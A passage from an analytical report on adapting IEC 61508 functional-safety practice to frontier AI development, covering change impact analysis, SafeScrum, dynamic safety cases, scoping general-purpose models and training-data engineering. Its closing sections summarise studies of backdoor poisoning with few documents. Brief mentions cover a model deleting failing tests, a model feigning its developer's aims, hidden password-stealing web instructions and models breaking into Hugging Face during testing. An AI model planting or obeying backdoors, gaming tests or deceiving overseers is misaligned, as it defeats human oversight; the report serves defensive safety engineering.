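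ISO/IEC 5338 allows teams to return to earlier stages more explicitly than IEC 61508 does, although its stages still have an order. A team can repeatedly revise a reactor's hazard analysis or retrain a bank's detector and still conform to the standard it follows.

### Analysing a change before making it

The lifecycles differ more clearly in what a team must do before returning to an earlier phase. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before a modification, and the result determines which phase the team returns to. The 1997 draft also requires the organisation to specify how people request a change, who has the authority to approve it, and how to keep unauthorised items out of service.

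ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* describes how this works for a safety instrumented system, such as the reactor's trip. A competent person or team assesses the change and writes a report, and another competent, independent person reviews and approves it.

The duty can affect much of engineers' daily work. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company whose industrial control system dates from the 1980s and needs SIL 2 certification. The hundreds of engineers around the world who work on the system have to analyse every change to the source code before making it. They fill in a form with questions such as whether the problem is safety critical, which library items the change affects and how it affects the system's general functions. The completed forms become a crucial part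 of the safety case that the company presents to an external assessor.

By contrast, the passage in ISO/IEC 5338 that lets teams return to earlier phases sets no conditions for doing so. The standard does include configuration management, the general process for controlling versions and changes, but a team could use that process to judge a change by its cost and compatibility without asking whether it creates a hazard. The outline for machine learning treats retraining as an ordinary step.

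Suppose two teams each go through the lifecycle loop ten times a year, changing their product each time, and the seventh change causes an accident. The first team wrote down beforehand which hazards each change might affect, so it can look for the mistaken assumption in its seventh analysis. The second team has only the results of the tests it happened to run.

The texts support the view that the duty to analyse impact matters more than the loops. But IEC 61508 states that duty most plainly for phase 15, when a validated plant is already in service, and its general passage on development encourages iteration without mentioning an impact analysis. The contrast with 5338 is therefore greatest after validation and smaller while a team is still working out its first design.

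The EU Code comes closest to IEC 61508 here, because a developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing a change that undermines the case for a model's safety. But the developer can still retrain the model before assessing what the change does.

An engineer who replaces a pressure sensor can list the parts of the shutdown system that depend on it, but a researcher who adds a month of reinforcement learning can't list everything it will affect, because training may alter behaviour that has no obvious connection with the new tasks. A team that analyses the impact honestly might conclude that everything could change. That would still be useful, because under the logic of IEC 61508 the team would then have to repeat all the earlier safety tests instead of a convenient selection.

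### SafeScrum

Software engineers faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. In Scrum, a popular method, a team takes the most important items from a list called a backlog, works on them for a few weeks in a "sprint", shows the result to the customer and revises the list. *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018), a survey of research, describes a conflict between agile methods such as Scrum and safety standards, which suggest identifying and analysing hazards up front. Agile methods handle changing requirements well but offer no practical guidance on change impact analysis.

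Documentation is another problem. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues point out in *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard* that IEC 61508 relies heavily on documents to show that people have carried out every required activity, while agile methods explicitly aim to reduce documentation.

SafeScrum adapts Scrum for software that has to meet IEC 61508. In the original proposal, Stålhane and colleagues include only software development in the sprints. The team completes phases 1 to 4, including the hazard analysis, before the first sprint. It then keeps two backlogs, one for ordinary functions and one for safety requirements, with references showing which functions affect which safety requirements. Stålhane and colleagues had observed that safety requirements stay fairly stable while functions change a great deal.

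A sprint commonly lasts 30 days. During each one, the team records which code implements which requirement, and at the end it validates the new software for both function and safety. An independent safety validator can take part. People outside the sprints decide on any new safety requirements. A final validation follows the last sprint. The authors expected it to be shorter than usual because the team would already have validated most of the system sprint by sprint.

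Three experts went through all 372 sections of the standard's software part, including bullet points, to see whether the method could conform. In the first round, they had doubts about 49. After they moved planning and other work outside the sprints, 15 remained that would require both the Scrum team and the assessor to be flexible. Seven of these concerned documentation and proof of conformance, four design, three planning and one traceability. Some IEC 61508 assessors confirmed that they would accept photographs of whiteboard discussions, with a list of the people present, as proof.

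The method's designers did this exercise on paper, and later experience was more mixed. *Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software* (2016) describes an industrial case in which Scrum's built-in checks were not enough, because the standard added so many requirements to the process. The researchers worked with the team and an independent assessor to define extra tasks for a quality assurance role within the team.

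*SafeScrum*, a history of the method by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that helped develop it, reports that several certification bodies agreed in 2015 to accept the method, though a few experts on the IEC 61508 committee had at first opposed it. SINTEF also found that some manufacturers issued their safety case up to six months after finishing the code. That delay undermines the benefit of fast sprints, so SafeScrum's developers extended the method to build the safety case from the first day of a project.

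The method also changed in smaller ways. Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018), in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, review 50 agile practices and adapt many of them. In Scrum's short daily meeting, for instance, each person usually answers three questions about progress, plans and problems. The adapted version adds a fourth question, whether the completed work affects safety. If someone answers yes, the people with the right knowledge stay behind to deal with it. If the team thinks the safety requirements should change, it starts an impact analysis.

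Myklebust and colleagues accept that teams writing safety-critical software can't ship code as often as other software teams. Continuous integration, in which programmers merge and test their changes all the time, is harder for these teams because a new version may need a finished safety case and an assessor's involvement. They therefore integrate in steps, often after several sprints. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) notes that SafeScrum also calls for repeated safety audits, so that independent validation covers the process as well as the product.

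SafeScrum makes a fairly good case that a team can work in short cycles and still satisfy an IEC 61508 assessor, provided the hazard analysis comes first. Its evidence about safety is much weaker, because none of these accounts compares accidents or dangerous faults with those in traditionally run projects.

A frontier developer could borrow SafeScrum's two backlogs quite easily, because a requirement not to help with nerve agents will probably outlast many changes to a model's coding skills. The increments are harder to borrow. They are small additions that a team can validate separately, and a pretraining run that lasts for months produces none. Rounds of post-training are closer to sprints in length, but each one changes the same set of weights.

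### Safety cases that change with the system

Some safety engineers would rather keep the safety argument itself up to date. Mälardalen University's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a dynamic safety case, which lets people reassess and revise their reasoning during development and again after deployment, using data from operation. Suppose a safety case relies on the claim that a filter lets through one dangerous request in 100, and monitoring shows that it now lets through five. The developer can then see which conclusions depended on that claim.

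AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives two examples of how a safety case that develops along with the model could help a frontier developer. Engineers could consult it when deciding whether to train the model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank. If someone posts a way around the safeguards on social media, an incident team could check whether the safety case written at release had allowed for such an attack.

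*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case that expires, for a hypothetical model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain. The case includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for further training of up to about 10% of the original compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the developer uses up the margin, it must prepare a new case. If it added 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning each month, it would need a new case in the third month.

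A fixed trigger of this kind is easy to check, and the developer can't argue that it doesn't apply. But it measures only the size of a change, not its content. A short round of fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals might use less than a thousandth of the margin. An IEC-style impact analysis would be more likely to catch that, so a developer would do well to use both.

Buhl and colleagues also set a target in their sketch, defining unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Their argument relies on the model being too weak to cause such harm, and they don't claim that the sketch would be sufficient even for models of the near future.

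Most of their discussion concerns the decision to deploy, and Feakins and colleagues criticise this whole line of work for focusing on it. They also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one step of development affect the others. Their own example covers two hazardous events: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, and a model only pretending to share its developer's aims. For each, they base their argument on measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards.

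For weapons, for example, the developer first acknowledges that it can't remove all the dangerous knowledge from so much training data. It then trains the model on human preferences, which helps but leaves gaps, and adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering. Finally, a named risk owner accepts the remaining risks, including side effects of the training such as flattering users more.

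That example takes its evidence from published research on various models, so it shows the form of an argument but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. Conventional safety cases have been used for longer, and most practitioners believe they work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do.

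## Defining concept and scope for a model without an intended purpose

Before an early hazard analysis, a developer has to decide what to analyse. Under IEC 61508, the team does this in the concept and scope phases by describing the equipment and its surroundings and drawing a boundary around them. This works for a reactor, which stays in one place and does one job. It is harder for a frontier model, because users choose its tasks and that flexibility is much of what the developer sells.

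One example is a chatbot that answers questions from the public and can write programs and run them in a workspace on the developer's computers. It can also read web pages while it works, and customers can connect the workspace to their own files and servers.

### Where the first two phases break down

The concept phase needs equipment under control, which the standard, as quoted in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, defines as "equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant" used for manufacturing, transport, medicine or other activities. The chatbot's servers are equipment, but the harm that worries people comes from what its answers and programs do elsewhere. When someone runs one of those programs, the equipment under control is whatever the program acts on, such as a water company's pump or a bank's payroll database. The developer can't describe these systems, because it may never hear about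 them.

If the definition of equipment can cover air traffic, as Fowler holds, a developer could call the whole chatbot service the equipment. But an air traffic team knows the size of its airspace and what flies through it, whereas the developer knows less about how people will use the chatbot.

A reactor team records who works nearby and which laws apply. The chatbot's developer can't easily do the same, because people use the chatbot in homes, schools, hospitals and power stations in dozens of countries. Suppose the coding tool wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 tasks and carries out 10 million tasks a day. Most of the 100 wrong deletions each day might destroy a student's practice folder, but one could destroy a hospital's medication records. The developer can measure the failure rate, but it can't work out the risk without knowing where the tool is running.

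The team then has to decide what the scope includes. The reactor team could leave out the road tankers because they stay outside the plant. If the chatbot's developer leaves out customers' servers, a customer can still connect one to the chatbot the next day. The developer also has to decide whether to include the public code libraries that the chatbot installs and web pages with hidden instructions to copy a password.

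Finally, the team needs a list of hazardous events. Reactor analysts can check theirs against every vessel, pipe and chemical. They may still miss something, but they know what they have covered. The chatbot's developer has no comparable inventory of its uses to check against. An event missing from the list gets no safety function in phase 4 and no share of the risk reduction in phase 5. An existing filter might happen to stop it, but nobody would know how reliably.

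The AI standards don't fill this gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a literature review, points out that committees wrote most AI risk management standards for narrow systems, before frontier models appeared.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Product safety rules usually take their boundary from what a product is for. The EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, resemble those in Guide 51 from ISO/IEC:

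| Term | EU AI Act | Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (Act) or intended use (Guide 51) | The use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation | Use that follows the information supplied or, if there is none, "generally understood patterns of usage" |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems | Use the supplier did not intend, but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" |

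The Act's reference to other systems is useful for the coding chatbot, because another company's AI agent might send it a harmful instruction. The entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in the terms database of ISS, the Serbian standards institute, has a similar definition and includes a note that misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

Both definitions of misuse depend on knowing the intended use. A chair maker can predict that people will stand on chairs to change light bulbs, because everyone knows what chairs are for and what people do with them. Guide 51 requires standards writers to consider unintended uses that are predictable from users' collective experience. Users have no such experience with an ability that a model has just gained.

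The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts it on the market. This definition doesn't specify a purpose. But the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so its terms provide no way to describe how well a model performs on its own.

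The chatbot is a system, so it does need an intended purpose. Adding a coding tool doesn't put it in a new category, because the European Commission considers that the definitions of systems and models already cover AI agents. But Bertuzzi (2025) observed in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that intended purpose "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. Some providers were already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure through usage policies that exclude high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties under the Act.

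Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose and the system is classified as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes the banned use. A chatbot advertised for "any task at work" would therefore probably be high-risk even if its terms forbade employers to screen job applicants with it. If the provider clearly excluded screening in all its materials, an employer who adapted the chatbot for screening anyway could take on the provider's duties.

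The draft isn't binding, but it gives developers a good reason to write down what their products are not for. It is much less useful for hazard analysis. A purpose that covers every use gives the team no starting point, and a ban on screening shifts legal responsibility to the employer without making the screening fairer.

### A component with stated assumptions

Makers of sensors and computer chips have a milder version of the same problem, since they don't know which plant or car will contain their parts. Under IEC 61508, a supplier that claims a part complies must provide a safety manual with it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls a part designed without a specific car in mind a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down its assumptions about what a car will require and designs the part to fit them. The carmaker later checks the assumptions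 against the real car, and if one is wrong, the part or the car usually has to change.

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why both the manufacturer and the system designer are necessary. The manufacturer has the part's failure data and knows which application it assumed. The system designer knows the other protections, the process, the environment, and the testing and maintenance facilities. Nobody can class a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. For example, a valve that sticks shut is safe on a fuel line but dangerous on a cooling line. Likewise, a chatbot's refusal to write attack code is safe when a thief asks for it, but could be dangerous when a hospital's engineer urgently needs it to test a repair.

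A safety manual for the coding chatbot might list the assumptions that the workspace has no connection to live systems, that a programmer reads every program before using it, and that the customer keeps backups. It would also give the rate of wrong deletions under those conditions. This would be better than a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, because a bank could check each assumption before connecting its payroll database.

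A frontier model is difficult to describe as a part. Its safety manual would have to set out what it does and how it can fail, with evidence for each claim, and The 61508 Association notes that more flexible parts need more detail. The manual for a configurable controller, for example, has to list which arrangements of its components can reach which safety integrity level (SIL). Nobody could make such a list for a frontier model, because it would have to cover every combination of prompt, tool and connected server.

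A long service record wouldn't solve this problem. IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer justify a part by its past operation only if the part's functions are clearly restricted and specified. A model without an intended purpose doesn't meet that condition, even after a billion trouble-free conversations. The method also relies on a competent engineer to read the manual, but most members of the public won't read it, and someone who steals the model will ignore it.

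### Scoping by dangerous capability

Without an intended purpose to work from, a developer can start from what the model could help someone do. Company safety frameworks set their capability thresholds this way. The AI Act similarly ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so an old model can drop below it without becoming any less dangerous.

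For the chatbot, the team would ask whether the model can use its coding tool to break into a well-defended network. Evaluators can test that without a list of customers and before the developer's own staff start using the model. Capability is therefore the most practical starting point early in development, when there is no product to analyse.

The drawback is that capability is only a proxy for risk. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A score on a hacking test doesn't give a probability of harm per year. Suppose the chatbot succeeds in one in ten attempted break-ins. If 50 criminals each try once a year, they will manage five break-ins on average, and if 5,000 try, 500, but the score will be the same. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect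 such context, so developers no longer tie safeguards to concrete scenarios of harm, which makes the safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

Scoping by dangerous capability would also miss the 100 wrong deletions a day, because deleting a file is an ordinary ability. It would not reliably reveal violations of fundamental rights either, such as unfair treatment of job applicants.

Many developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

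### One deployment at a time

A team can apply most of the IEC 61508 method if it waits until the model has a particular use. Suppose a bank connects the chatbot to its payroll database to produce reports. The equipment is then the database, and the surroundings are the payroll office and the bank's network. The hazardous events include deleting the records on payday, paying the wrong people and exposing everyone's salary.

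Calculating the required risk reduction also becomes possible again. If the bank runs 200,000 tasks a year and the chatbot makes a wrong deletion once in 100,000 tasks, the bank can expect two wrong deletions a year. If it will tolerate one in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, its protections have to reduce the rate by a factor of 100.

This analysis is sound for the bank, but combining every customer's analysis doesn't produce one for the model. If 5,000 customers each tolerate one wrong deletion in 50 years, together they tolerate 100 a year. If the developer updates the model six times a year and each customer revisits its analysis each time, that makes 30,000 reviews a year. A fault in one update could also affect many customers on the same day, which no single customer's analysis would show.

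The responsibilities of different companies are also hard to separate. One company may develop a model, run it as a service and build products on it, while its customers fine-tune the model for others. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list what each part of such a system depends on, or who is responsible where the parts meet. One proposed remedy they mention is an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components.

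Some hazards arise before any deployment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in a test environment, so an analysis that began with a customer's product would have started too late. The public chatbot is also a deployment, and analyzing it separately doesn't narrow its range of uses.

### An operating domain

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. This domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. Evidence that a car is safe in those conditions doesn't show that it is safe on city streets in snow.

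Khlaaf argues that assessing the risks of general models has become intractable because nobody has defined such conditions for them. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. On this view, AI assessors should likewise assess the risks of each intended use separately, rather than having to start with every conceivable task.

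The proposed domain has five categories, which a developer might fill in like this for finance departments that use the coding chatbot:

| Category | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Application | Finance: programs that produce reports |
| Users and other people involved | Finance staff; employees whose records the programs read |
| Vector (where a hazard can enter or spread) | Prompts, input data, installed code, server connections |
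| Protected characteristics | Language, disability and other traits that could affect how the system treats people |
| Assets | Payroll records, money, computing power |

Assessors work through the categories, look for hazards that arise when entries interact, and rate each hazard by severity and frequency. They then add protections and rate the hazard again, repeating until no undesirable risk remains. One domain could cover many banks that use the chatbot under the same conditions, so each bank would not have to start its assessment from scratch.

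Khlaaf co-wrote an earlier hazard framework for code-writing models, and now criticises its sources of hazard, such as "system design", as too general to guide a systematic search. The new categories are more specific, but choosing one main entry from each of the last four gives 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations for a single application, and Khlaaf lists 17 example applications. Assessors would have to pass over most combinations quickly and could easily miss an unfamiliar hazard.

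Developers also need to enforce a domain. A self-driving car can check its location and allow self-driving only on the motorway. The chatbot's developer can stop the workspace from connecting to live servers. But a program that scans a network for weaknesses may be identical whether the network's owner or a thief requests it, so limits on purpose are much harder to enforce than limits on connections.

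Specifying a domain also doesn't establish how often the model will fail in it. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to other work, and notes that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

A developer would therefore need to combine these approaches. Capability tests can set the scope while the model is in development and internal use. The developer can then give business customers a manual of assumptions, so that they can analyse their own deployments or work within a shared operating domain. Public chatbots remain the hardest case because their users have no common purpose and no engineer to check the assumptions.

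### Unresolved questions about scope

Ziosi and colleagues list four open problems in setting the scope of risk management for frontier models. The first is how to get developers to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuses in practice. The second is how to draw consistent boundaries around systems that people assemble from several companies' parts and reuse in new settings. The third is how to design legal categories that work across countries and that companies can't game. The fourth is how to consult affected people in a way that changes what developers do.

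Ziosi and colleagues treat only the boundary problem as a challenge to established risk management, and classify the other three as shortcomings in implementation. That classification seems too optimistic about misuse. They call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially when a model's capabilities depend on prompts and connected tools, and report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Even a diligent developer would struggle, because the definitions of misuse start from an intended use that a general-purpose model doesn't have.

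They also leave open when a developer should settle its risk management objectives. Existing frameworks often place scope and objectives early and recommend continual revision, but a frontier developer may not know enough at the start to set either with confidence. IEC 61508 lets teams move back and forth between scope and hazard analysis, so the developer could write a provisional scope before pretraining, based on the abilities it expects the model to have and the connections it plans to allow. A later plan to give the coding tool access to customers' servers would be a reason to reopen the scope before connecting any of them.

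## Data engineering and knowledge acquisition

After setting a provisional scope, a developer has to choose what the model will learn from. Training data shapes most of a model's behaviour, so a lifecycle that covered only the code would miss much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. ISO/IEC 5338 covers this work in AI data engineering and knowledge acquisition, two of the three processes it adds to the older catalogues.

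### AI data engineering

In AI data engineering, a team gathers, labels and prepares data, and keeps track of its origin and history. For its fraud detector, the bank might gather two years of card payments and use later customer complaints to label each one honest or fraudulent. It then removes duplicates, converts currencies and sets some payments aside for testing. Provenance records show where each item came from, and lineage records show what the bank has since done to it. If one office mislabelled its frauds for a month, the bank can use these records to find every model trained on the bad labels.

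ISO/IEC 5338 puts data engineering and knowledge acquisition before training but also expects teams to update the data later. Even after accepting a dataset, the bank may need further rounds of development or retraining to keep the data in line with its business.

### Knowledge acquisition

Knowledge acquisition means finding, collecting and refining knowledge, then converting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can process. A knowledge engineer usually does this. At a bank, the engineer might interview a fraud investigator, who explains that thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before buying something expensive. The engineer turns this into a rule that flags any payment over €500 made within an hour of one under €2. The investigator then points out that parking machines also take tiny payments, so the engineer adds an exception.

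Knowledge acquisition mainly suits hand-built models, whose rules come straight from experts. ISO/IEC 5338's outlines of the key steps include knowledge acquisition only for hand-built models and data engineering only for machine learning. The standard's definition of knowledge acquisition comes from a general computing vocabulary published in 2015.

In practice, both kinds of model need both kinds of input, as the standard states. The bank needs past payments to test its rules, and its data scientists need the investigator's help to choose and prepare the data for a learned model.

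### The ten stages of ISO/IEC 8183

ISO and IEC gave data its own lifecycle in July 2023, five months before they published 5338. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 8183, is meant to bring order to the many data lifecycles already in use for purposes such as data quality, bias and governance. It has ten stages:

| Stage | What the bank might do |
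|---|---|
| 1. Idea conception | Ask whether AI could spot stolen cards |
| 2. Business requirements | Decide whether to invest further in the idea |
| 3. Data planning | Work out which payment records it needs |
| 4. Data acquisition | Collect or buy the records |
| 5. Data preparation | Clean and label them |
| 6. Building a model | Train the detector and check it |
| 7. System deployment | Connect it to live payments |
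| 8. System operation | Score new payments |
| 9. Data decommissioning | Delete, archive or reuse the records |
| 10. System decommissioning | Switch the detector off |

Data passes through stages 3 to 9, while the other three concern the whole system. Teams can combine, skip or revisit stages. Separating the last two stages lets the bank retire its detector but keep the payment records for a successor. The separation is less useful for a frontier model, because deleting the training text does not delete what the model learned from it.

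The framework supports governance, usefulness, data quality and data security, but doesn't list safety as an objective. A collection of papers on nerve agents could be accurate, well documented and securely stored, and still teach a model something dangerous.

Other lifecycles also cover data unevenly. *AI lifecycle from a data-driven perspective* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews twenty AI lifecycle models and finds six roles for data: describing the problem, training the model, validating it, measuring its performance, helping people find ethical problems such as bias, and documenting the work. The paper concludes that lifecycles undervalue documentation, and only two of the twenty have a separate stage for documenting the model.

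### Data as configuration in IEC 61508

IEC 61508's definition of software includes data, as the chip maker Analog Devices explains in *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices*. But the software part of the standard's 2010 edition has no lifecycle phase for data. It covers data mainly in an annex of guidance on "data driven systems", which are finished systems that engineers adapt to a particular site by entering data. For example, a railway company can use the same signalling program at every station and load a different track layout at each.

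Relevant errors include wrong units, a corrupted download, an uncontrolled change and an obstacle missing from an air traffic database. For a device with only a few settings, engineers must specify each item, verify that the running device contains the right data, validate every combination and prevent later changes. More configurable systems also need checks that the data is consistent and matches the real-world objects it describes, such as the actual track.

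The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, likewise treats data as user settings and calibration values. The third edition of IEC 61508 seems unlikely to change this much. In its 2025 draft, IEC renamed the annex to cover "systems configured by application data". The draft also defines "software lifecycle data", but as all data produced during the software's lifecycle, such as specifications and test results.

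A device's settings select among behaviours that engineers have already built, whereas training data creates a model's behaviour. Engineers can test all 1,024 combinations of ten on/off settings, but they cannot exhaustively test the effects of trillions of words of training data. The duties to specify the data, control changes to it and verify that the right data was used would still make sense for a frontier model.

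Data safety guidance leaves a similar gap. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) calls large language models "very heavily data-driven", but its guidance excludes most of their known hazards because they arise from society, the wider system or the algorithm. The filtering and poisoning experiments described below suggest that this scope is too narrow, because changing the data alone can remove or create a hazard.

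### Representative of what?

ISO/IEC 5338 explains that machine learning depends on "sufficient, representative data". The meaning is fairly clear for the fraud detector, whose training payments should resemble the payments it will see. If four in ten live payments come from phones, roughly four in ten training payments should too, or the bank should have a reason for the difference.

A general-purpose model has no such reference population. Suppose Welsh makes up 0.01% of the text on the web and 0.1% of the questions people ask a chatbot. A developer could call its data representative if the share of Welsh matched either figure. It could also argue for much more Welsh, because the model's refusals are weaker in that language. These choices lead to different datasets, and the definition of "representative" is too vague to show which is right.

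A developer may also want unrepresentative training data for safety reasons. Leaving out papers on nerve agents makes the data less like the web, and adding thousands of examples of rare emergencies makes it less like ordinary use. The requirement that data be representative works better for test data, because each test can have its own defined use. A developer testing whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Welsh can check whether the test questions resemble those a determined Welsh speaker would try.

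### Accepting a dataset nobody can read

When the bank buys labelled payments, it can return a bad delivery to the supplier. A developer that copies text from the web usually has no contract with the people who wrote it, and no supplier has promised that the text is accurate or harmless, so the developer itself decides whether to accept the data it collected.

The developer of a frontier model can't read all the training data before accepting it. Some of the K2-Horizon models were trained on about 22 trillion tokens in one phase. At 300 tokens a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need roughly 600,000 years to read that much. The developer therefore has to accept the method used to prepare the data instead of the contents. It can record which sites the text came from, measure how often the filters make mistakes on samples labelled by experts, and train small models on the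 data to look for problems.

These checks give a named person something to approve, but each has a weakness. A filter's error rate on English biology papers may not hold for Russian forum posts, and a small model may not learn things that a large one would. Outsiders have even less information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents that describe released models, often omit how much data the developer filtered out.

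### Synthetic data, training environments and written principles

Much of what shapes a frontier model today comes from sources other than web text, including synthetic data, which other models generate. Synthetic data fits fairly well into the data standards because the scope of ISO/IEC 8183 includes creating data. But its provenance record should identify the model that generated it and include the instructions given to that model. Otherwise, a developer who later finds a fault in the generating model won't know which datasets it affected.

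Reinforcement learning environments fit less well. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts. The model produces its own training examples during training, so there is no finished dataset to accept in advance. The scoring program also acts as a requirement. If it rewards a coding model whenever all the tests pass, the model may learn to delete the failing tests. A developer would have to review the environment as data, software and specification at once, but ISO/IEC 5338 divides those reviews among several processes.

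Some developers also write principles for how a model should behave and use them in training. This is close to knowledge acquisition, as is paying chemists to write example answers, because people work out what good judgement looks like and put it into a usable form. The bank's €500 rule runs exactly as written, but a model trained on a principle may learn only part of it, so the developer has to test what the model learned as well as review what people wrote.

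### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping a dangerous subject out of a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One learned from unfiltered text, and the others from text without documents related to biological threats.

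A keyword search checked every document and cleared more than 90% of them. In the strict version, the researchers removed the rest, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked flagged documents from the final phase and restored many of them, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

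The filtered models scored about as well as chance on questions about biological threats when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps, to try to restore the missing knowledge. This largely failed, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing post-training safeguards.

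This is good evidence that early data decisions can achieve something later fixes can't, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when given one, so a model with web search could find some of what its developers had removed. The test questions covered harmless knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to cause harm, and the models were small and had no chat training.

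Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

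In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, so that less useful text was lost. An article on the history of London, for example, could lose a few sentences about treating plague and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related biology. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though frontier models are far larger than any they tested.

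Filtering may be harder for subjects where helpful and harmful knowledge overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists hacking as an unresolved case because defenders and attackers study the same flaws. It is also unclear whether a model could develop a dangerous ability from data that a filter correctly passed as harmless.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

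An attacker can also poison the training data by adding documents to it. One common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to try to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

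The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models learned from more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

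Inspecting samples would rarely catch an attack this small. If clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's data would contain about 260 million of them, and roughly one document per million would be poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues tested simple, mostly harmless behaviours and did not check whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive realistic post-training. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

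Later results on whether backdoors survive post-training are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted only in pretraining data could survive clean post-training without showing up in capability tests, and that it persisted more strongly in larger models. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Developers therefore can't rely on post-training to remove backdoors introduced through training data.

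### Safety requirements for a data phase

The experiments are a fairly strong reason to treat data as a phase with its own safety requirements. The phase would start from the preliminary hazard analysis and produce an approved dataset, with a record of its sources, the subjects the developer removed, the filters' measured error rates and who accepted the remaining risk. Someone independent of the training team would check the record before the large training run, because Rathi and Radford note that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

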